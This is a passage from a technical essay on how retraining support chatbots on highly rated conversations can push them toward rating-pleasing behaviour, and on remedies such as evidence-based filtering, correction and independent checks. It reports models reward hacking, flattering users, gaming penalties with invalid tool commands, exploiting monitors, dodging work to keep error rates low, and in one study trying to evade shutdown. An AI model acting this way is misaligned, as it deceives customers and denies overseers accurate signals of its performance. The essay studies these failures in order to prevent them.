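A model might also carry a habit to tasks it never trained on. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with expert iteration. They built multiple-choice tasks in which a dishonest or unhelpful answer earned the highest score. In one task, a person stated an opinion and asked whether the model shared it, and agreeing scored highest.

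In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 questions and then trained on the highest-scoring answer to each. By the end, it chose the reward-hacking answer 2.6 times as often as before on four kinds of task it had not trained on. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about handling email to 19 points on one about selecting code.

The model also wrote private notes that were not scored before each answer. After training, it more often used these notes to consider what the other person believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. This reasoning became more common because it came before high-scoring answers. The same could happen with a support bot's working notes.

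A second experiment resembles a single round of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on all of its answers to the opinion questions and another on only the sycophantic ones. The copy trained on only sycophantic answers did more reward hacking on every other kind of task except email and code selection. It also scored lower on tasks where the honest answer earned the highest reward.

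These results warn of what could happen at a support desk, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Every question in the 15-round experiment rewarded a bad answer, whereas most support problems reward real help. The tricks were simple, and the study used two versions of one old model. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers was still very uncertain how important the effect would be in practice.

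*School of Reward Hacks* found similar generalization in newer models, including GPT-4.1. After fine-tuning on harmless tricks, the models gamed other tasks and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misbehavior, such as trying to evade shutdown. The training examples were again deliberate tricks, whereas three-quarters of the disputes kept after one round in the refund example are honest, so training would push a support bot much less toward this behavior.

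### Feedback at ChatGPT and Cursor

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

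In a trial on a small share of traffic before the launch, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no serious problem. But none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive numbers and launched it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, the company was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

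The live trial was a real-world version of the dashboard in the refund example. It measured users' approval, which the training had partly aimed at, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that it would let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the trial numbers are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

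The case does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part. OpenAI also trained the model using reinforcement learning with several rewards. The company still considers user feedback a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-reward replies. The reweighting formula gives a similar condition for training on a filtered log.

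More recently, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has been retraining its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a new version can go live every five hours, after automated tests, which is much faster than a monthly support cycle. In live comparisons, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

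Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as bad examples. The model also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalized bad code but not missing code. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

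The first trick would not help a bot trained by plain filtering, because such training has no negative examples, so a discarded conversation and a failed one have the same effect. The second trick depends on the metric. For example, selecting for Intercom's resolution flag would discourage clarifying questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each attempted hack works like a bug report. That is fair for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but it applies less to a customer who cannot see whether the bot has issued a refund. Cursor also found its second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which measures behavior rather than approval.

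### Support assistants in the field

Learning from selected support conversations can also work well. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied an assistant that suggested replies to human support agents at a large software company. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it, 5,172 in all. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced ones about 30% more. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often.

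The assistant's developer selected training data more by agent than by individual conversation. According to *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, the developer fine-tuned a model based on GPT-3 on labeled conversations from top performers. This is still selection by outcome, but luck affects it less than it affects a filter on single ratings. One customer in a good mood can give a poor reply a 5, but a poor agent would need many such customers to rank as a top performer. Human agents also read every suggestion before using it, so they could stop a false promise from reaching a customer.

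The gains seem to come from good practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the methods of more skilled workers to newer ones. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from it.

The most skilled agents gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, yet they followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, retrained versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems. A filter cannot supply the missing ideas because it only selects from replies that agents have written.

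*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba with human agents who handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems by chat on its shopping platform Taobao. The company gave a randomly chosen group of agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Those agents worked faster and got higher ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days.

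This is direct evidence that ratings can improve even when agents don't solve more problems, which Potteiger's comparison of ratings and estimates could not test. The higher ratings may still have been deserved, since customers got quicker answers and had to write less, and both are part of good service. But a company that looked only at ratings would conclude that its agents had become better at fixing problems. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers contacted support again, possibly because the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

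The two studies' results on customer satisfaction differ somewhat. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, customers surveyed in the American study were also happier, but Ni and colleagues interpret that study as finding no average effect on service quality. The studies involved different assistants and different work, so both results could be right.

At T-Tech, the company that checked its operators' factual claims, Stoianov and colleagues compared bots that answered customers directly. One learned by imitating selected GPT-5.5 conversations. Another learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded claims supported by its documents and customer records. In a nine-day trial, the first closed 82.2% of conversations without a human, and the second closed 84.4%. Experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the first bot's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.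 A company that compared only closure rates would have seen a difference of about two points and missed the more than threefold difference in critical errors.

A third bot was also rewarded for matching the templates of human operators' answers. A judge model preferred it to the second bot in 74.2% of non-tied offline comparisons based on those templates, but with real customers it closed only 78.6% of conversations. Training had done more to make the bot resemble a good agent than to make it useful.

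A larger trial then compared the second bot with T-Tech's old scripted bot. The second bot closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, against 63.3% for the old one, and 28.9% of its customers contacted the company again within 48 hours, against 34.1%. A bot can therefore close more conversations and also help customers more, at least when training rewards supported facts as well as closure.

### A missing experiment

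No published trial appears to have retrained a support bot for several rounds on real conversations selected by customer satisfaction. In the closest work, Jiang and colleagues trained Keeta's food-delivery bot for five rounds on real conversations, but they used corrected failures rather than highly rated conversations.

| Study | Sign of approval | Users | Selection or training | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
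| Han and colleagues | Predicted heart | Real | Best-of-4 fine-tuning, with other rewards | Thousands of steps, then one live test |
| Pang and colleagues | Length or tone of next message | Real logs | Best-of-20, no retraining | None |
| Williams and colleagues | Rating | Simulated | KTO; briefly, imitation of top conversations | Repeated until ratings leveled off |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Automatic score | None | Best-of-5 fine-tuning | 15 |
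| OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Real | Reinforcement learning, with other rewards | One update |
| Jackson and colleagues | Response to code edits | Real | Reinforcement learning | As often as every five hours |

A company that already filters its logs could run the missing test at little cost. It would train one bot on highly rated conversations and another on a random sample of the same size, give each a share of the traffic, and have staff read some of the disputes without knowing which bot handled them. Staff would need to read about 100 disputes from each bot to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false promises from 10% to 25%, as in the first round of the refund example.

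## Ways to limit the pressure toward the rating

A company can reduce the pressure toward the rating when it chooses conversations, when it trains on them and when it decides whether to release the trained model. Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, changed all three steps in CARE, a system described by Jiang and colleagues. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the outside model then answering its customers, with a smaller model of its own.

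### Admitting conversations on evidence

Keeta started with conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled. Automatic checks removed those with jumbled languages, broken sequences of actions or too much text for the model. A screening model then read each remaining conversation alongside the tool results and business records, and labeled it "no problem", "problem" or "inconclusive". Only conversations labeled "no problem" could become training examples. The screener looked for errors it could locate in the record, such as a false claim to have contacted a courier. Low satisfaction, a long conversation or a request for a human did not count as proof of an error.

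In one conversation from Keeta's later inspections, a customer had canceled an order because the courier was late, and complained repeatedly that the refund had not arrived. The bot never gave a refund status and displayed an order from the wrong restaurant. A rating filter would probably have discarded this conversation. But the bot's tool had returned no order number, and in that case company procedure allowed the bot only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. The inspection found that the bot had acted correctly. Reaching that finding took 26 minutes and two reviews, so this kind of evidence takes far more work to gather than a star rating.

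In the refund example, suppose a check of the records catches every false promise and passes everything else. The new bot would refuse honestly in 78% of disputes and offer a permitted alternative in 22%. The check removes the false promises but doesn't favor the alternative, which is the better service. If a conversation must pass the check and also get a high rating, the mix becomes 58% refusals and 42% alternatives. The rating then affects only the selection among correct replies, where it does less harm.

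A check can also favor replies it cannot fault. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues removed training conversations in which a judge model had flagged the text answer for unsupported claims or broken rules. They kept conversations that ended without a text answer, since there was nothing to check. The share of the trained bot's answers with such faults fell from 19.5% to 13.6%. But the bot also answered fewer requests in text (60.2%, down from 70.5%) and more often exited without answering (22.9%, up from 15.2%). The reweighting formula predicts this shift, because exits always passed the check while some text answers failed it.

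Carefully selecting training conversations was not enough for Keeta either. Its first model passed 93.0% of simulated support cases, up from 79.0% before training. But inspectors confirmed an error in 6.42% of its cases, compared with 5.59% for the untrained model and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Its customer satisfaction was also 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model how to carry out support work, but not how to avoid the errors that appear only when it acts on its own.

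### Quotas for each kind of problem

In an early snapshot of Keeta's data, a single scenario made up 37.8% of the conversations. A random sample would have given it the same share of the training data. Keeta instead divided a fixed training budget as equally as the supply allowed. If category j has c_j admitted conversations, its quota is

n_j = min(c_j, λ)

where λ is set so that the quotas add up to the budget. Keeta applied the rule first to groups of regions, then to the scenarios within each group, and finally to individual regions.

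Suppose 450 password resets, 160 refund disputes and 30 rare device faults pass a shop's filter, and the shop wants 300 training examples. A proportional sample would contain 211 resets, 75 disputes and 14 faults. The quota rule gives 135, 135 and 30. This corrects the shift toward easy problems, but it cannot supply examples of a problem if no conversations about it passed the filter.

Quotas also don't change the replies within each category, so they can make a rating filter more harmful. If 25% of the kept disputes contain a false promise, the proportional sample has about 19 false promises and the balanced one has about 34, because it includes more disputes. Keeta avoided this by screening all conversations before setting the quotas and not using rejected conversations to refill them.

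### Repairing the first wrong decision

Once Keeta's model was serving part of the traffic, an outside model inspected its conversations around the clock. It was given the dialogue, tool results and policies, but not existing quality scores or which version of the bot had replied. An independent review then had to confirm each error it reported.

The system next looked for the cause. If a tool or a written procedure was at fault, staff repaired it and the conversation stayed out of the training data. The cause matters in cases like the Saudi refund inquiry, where the bot kept returning to the wrong order. A tool had repeatedly supplied it, so the fault may have been partly outside the model.

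If the bot was at fault, the system cut the conversation at the first wrong decision, since the later turns depended on it. Another outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the smallest correction that the bot could have justified at that moment. For example, if a tool reported only that a courier had not picked up an order, and the bot told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the correction could remove that claim but not add an order status that became known later. An independent verifier had to accept each correction before it entered the training set.

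Keeta did not train the bot to copy these corrections. It used on-policy self-distillation, in which the bot writes a fresh reply from the original point in the conversation. A frozen copy of the bot, which can also see the diagnosis and the correction, then assigns probabilities to the next token at each position in that reply. With q(v) as the copy's probability for token v and p(v) as the bot's, the loss at each position is

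max( 0, Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) ) ), summed over the copy's 32 most probable tokens

Training reduces this loss, which moves the bot toward what it would have written if it had known about the mistake. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities are already close, so training changes little.

The customer's rating plays no part in this. Jiang and colleagues rejected satisfaction as a training reward because ratings are sparse, partly reflect things like late couriers, and don't exist for simulated decisions.

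The table shows the model's results over five updates. The bad-case rate is the share of simulated cases in which inspectors confirmed an error. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between the model's satisfaction score and GPT-5.4's in the same weeks.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad-case rate | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
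| Update 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| Update 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| Update 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| Update 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| Update 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |

The last two differences in satisfaction are not statistically significant, so the model is at parity with GPT-5.4. Some of the improvement may also have come from fixes to the software around the model, but GPT-5.4 received those fixes at the same time, so they don't distort the satisfaction comparison within each period.

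For the fifth update, Keeta had only 280 corrections and tested two simpler ways to learn from them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected replies made the model issue tool calls without stopping. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the correction over the original mistake, produced a bot that handed customers to a human in its first turn. That bot passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly below the 1.97% of the version Keeta released, because it made few decisions that inspectors could fault.

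Ordinary fine-tuning probably failed because there was too little data. The same method had worked for Keeta's first model, with about 50 times as many examples. The comparison also tested only one training budget, so gentler fine-tuning might have worked.

Repair is the most demanding of these remedies. Keeta relied on outside models to find errors, explain them and write the corrections, and a person had to approve each release. If one of these models misjudges a certain kind of reply, its mistake can enter the training data. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how often the diagnoses are right or how well the inspections agree with human reviewers across languages.

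### Keeping the low-rated conversations

Return conditioning is a less resource-intensive way to learn from failures. It keeps every conversation and labels it with its score. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applied the same idea to general text. It marked each sentence or line as good or bad by whether its score reached a threshold, then prompted the model with the "good" marker to generate text. For a support desk, the main benefit is more training data, especially on rare faults.

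But if the company always asks for a high score, the pressure remains. A model that imitates perfectly ends up with the same policy as under filtering and makes false promises in 25% of the refund disputes. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, return conditioning also favors risky actions that sometimes produce very high returns.

Paster and colleagues account for luck by grouping similar behavior and labeling each example with its group's average score. The grouping must not reveal how chance events turned out. In their gambling game, the method reached the best possible score of 1.0, while ordinary conditioning scored about zero. In the puzzle game 2048, the method scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary conditioning.

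For a support bot, however, removing luck from the rating makes training optimize the rating more effectively. In the refund example, false promises have the highest average rating, so a bot asked for the highest average would make a false promise every time.

Labels are more useful when they record something besides the rating. A company could add a second label for whether its records support what the bot promised, then ask the bot for responses with both a high rating and a supported promise. If the labels are accurate, this produces the same mix of responses as filtering on both criteria, with no false promises, and the conversations a filter would discard remain in the training data.

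A related method adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes it before deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the instruction. A support desk could add "promise whatever will please the customer" to its training prompts.

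A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that this works because the instruction already makes the model show the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on it to show the trait everywhere. The model may still learn to show the trait when something in the conversation resembles the instruction.

The company has to know the flaw before it can name it, and the wording can matter a lot. In a test on sycophancy by Wichers and colleagues, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in one instruction made the instruction much less effective. But the instructions did not significantly harm the models' main skills when the training data did not contain the flaw, so wrongly guessing that a flaw is present may do little harm.

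### Judging a new version on other measures

However a company trains its bot, it can refuse to release a version that only the rating favors. Keeta ran each candidate through a simulated test of 559 cases, in which a refund existed only if the bot had issued a valid refund command. Telling the customer that the money was on its way had no effect. To pass a case, the bot had to take the required steps, avoid prohibited ones and leave the order in the right state. Inspectors then read the same conversations for errors, and Keeta combined the results:

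score = ½ × [ simulated cases passed + (100 − bad-case rate) ], with both in percent

A candidate's combined score had to be at least as high as that of the version in service. The bot that handed everyone to a human scored 56.6, against 96.1 for the version that Keeta released, so it did not qualify despite its low bad-case rate. A combined score still allows one measure to get worse if the other improves enough. In the fifth update, the bot's pass rate on simulated cases fell by 1.1 points, but its bad-case rate also fell, by 2.1 points.

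A chatbot can also be tested on live traffic, but the test needs a comparison group because customers, products and policies change. T-Tech's larger trial randomly assigned customers to the old scripted bot or the new bot. Assessors reviewed a mixture of conversations without knowing which bot had handled them, and an error category counted only if at least three of five assessors chose it. They found errors in 25.9% of the old bot's conversations and 9.3% of the new bot's.

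The new bot made errors about a third as often as the old one, but its average satisfaction rating was slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45, although the difference was not statistically significant. A company that looked only at ratings would have had no reason to switch to the new bot.

Repeat contacts are easier to count than errors and cover customers who never answer a survey. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also measured quality by whether customers came back, because only 115,243 of 680,676 chats had a rating. It also checked that the share of customers who left ratings stayed stable. At T-Tech, that share was 8.8% for the new bot and 10.1% for the old one, so the two bots' average ratings may reflect somewhat different customers.

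The result also depends on how long the company counts repeat contacts. T-Tech's new bot lowered the 48-hour repeat-contact rate by 5.2 percentage points but the five-day rate by only 2.9 points. A company can also check the bot's refund promises against payment records once the money should have arrived.

Some common live measures are too close to the training target to serve as an independent check. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a card-management agent judged in production by a customer survey and its self-service rate. For a bot trained on ratings or "resolved" flags, those would mostly measure what the filter had already selected for.

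Separate scores can make a survey more informative. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) uses a language model to estimate satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the product separately. If satisfaction with the agent rose while satisfaction with the outcome stayed flat, the company would have reason to look for behavior that merely pleases customers. The estimates still come from transcripts, so they cannot show that a refund never arrived.

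Human reviewers make mistakes too. In one T-Tech evaluation, the reviewing software garbled currency symbols, and reviewers blamed the bot for it in 139 of 1,025 answers. Human review is still the most common check. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on human review and 52% on a model as judge. In the study's interviews, every team that used a model judge paired it with human review.

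### Can a bot game the new checks?

One objection to these checks is that each is just another filter, and the evidence supports it. If a company selects conversations by an inspector's verdict, s(x, y) becomes the chance of satisfying the inspector, and retraining makes the bot better at doing so. Keeta's handoff bot kept its bad-case rate low by doing almost nothing, and a veto on false bookings had earlier led an assistant to talk customers out of booking. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded a bot only for making supported claims, it gave more evasive answers.

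Imperfect checks can still help. *Steering RL Training* compares ways to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Inaccurate monitors reduced cheating, but they also tended to make the model worse at programming. Dropping flagged answers from training, as a support desk's filter does, reduced cheating less than penalizing them, but penalties based on inaccurate monitors did more damage to the model's programming. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

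Reasoning can contain a bad habit even when the final answer is judged correctly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* collected programming solutions that a model had written under instructions encouraging it to cheat on the tests, removed every solution that cheated, and trained models on the rest without those instructions. GPT-4o cheated more often afterward. GPT-4.1 started with a high rate of cheating and cheated less afterward, but still more than it did after standard training.

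About half of the remaining reasoning mentioned a test case, and a third stated an intention to pass the tests. A support bot's working notes could show the same problem, even if every action in the kept conversations is correct. Leaving the notes out of the training targets might prevent this, but the researchers had not tested it.

The objection is correct that any check can be gamed, but some are harder to pass without doing the work. Promising a refund can earn a bot a 5 but won't create a payment record. If the bot issues a refund against policy to pass the payment check, a policy check can catch it. Checks work best together when a trick that passes one fails another. For example, Keeta's handoff bot avoided errors but failed the simulated cases.

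Requiring evidence of the right action is also safer than searching for known tricks. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can collect examples of good answers fairly easily, but cannot list every way to exploit a score.

A company should keep at least one measure out of both training and choosing between versions. When it uses a test to pick the best of many versions, the winner's score is partly luck. Stoianov and colleagues warn that their own offline results may be optimistic for this reason. Choosing versions this way creates weaker pressure toward the test than training on thousands of selected conversations, but the pressure builds up if the company keeps reusing the test.

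When a company stops selecting conversations by rating, the rating becomes more useful as an independent check. After Keeta's first update, the bad-case rate fell by a third while satisfaction dropped further behind GPT-5.4's. This may have been chance, since there were few ratings in that period, but it was a reason to look for faults that the inspectors had missed.

### Estimating the pressure applied so far

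A company that continues to filter by rating can estimate how far it has pushed its bot from the pass rates of each round. Let p_1 to p_k be the pass rates of the logs used in k rounds of retraining, and p_now the current bot's pass rate under the same filter. With perfect imitation, each reply's probability has changed by a factor of

s(x, y)^k / (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k)

Since s(x, y) is at most 1, the log(1/p) limit for one round extends to several rounds by adding the limits together. A tighter limit uses the current pass rate. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor above over the current bot's replies. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log s(x, y) is at most log p_now, so

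KL(πk ‖ π0) ≤ log(p_now / p_1) + log(p_now / p_2) + … + log(p_now / p_k)

After three rounds of the refund example, the current bot's pass rate is 66.7%, which gives:

| Round | Pass rate of the log | log(1/p) | log(p_now / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 44.4% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 57.6% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 2.50 nats | 1.29 nats |

The bot has actually moved 1.12 nats, so the second total is a good estimate. It also handles missing surveys better. If a steady 5% of customers answer, the low response rate inflates every log(1/p) but cancels out of p_now / p.

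The first total still gives a useful limit on harm. No reply can have become more than e^2.50, or about 12, times as common. If the original bot made a mistake in one of every 10,000 disputes, that mistake could now appear in at most about 12.

The company has to calculate this separately for each kind of problem. If half of the traffic is password resets with a steady 90% pass rate, the pooled pass rates give a total of only 0.46 nats, which hides most of the change in disputes. The pass rate must also reflect every selection rule, including any tie-breaker.

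If the company keeps the top 10% every month, the pass rate never changes, so the tighter estimate is zero however far the bot has moved. The company can then use only the first total, which grows by 2.30 nats a month. Outside events can also distort the tighter estimate. If a faster courier makes customers happier, p_now rises even though the bot is the same. The company could measure how much of the rise came from such events by having the original bot serve a small comparison group.

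Pass rates don't show whether the bot changed for the better or worse, since a bot that learned to look up orders properly could have the same pass rates as one that learned to make false promises. They also don't capture changes caused by the training process rather than the selection, such as the collapse of Keeta's fine-tuned model.

A company with access to both models' probabilities can directly measure how far the current bot has moved from the original. It samples the current bot's replies, computes log πk(y | x) − log π0(y | x) for each, and averages the results. The average includes the side effects of training and does not depend on customers' ratings. But it counts harmless changes in wording as well as changes in refund policy, so staff still have to read the replies that have become much more likely.
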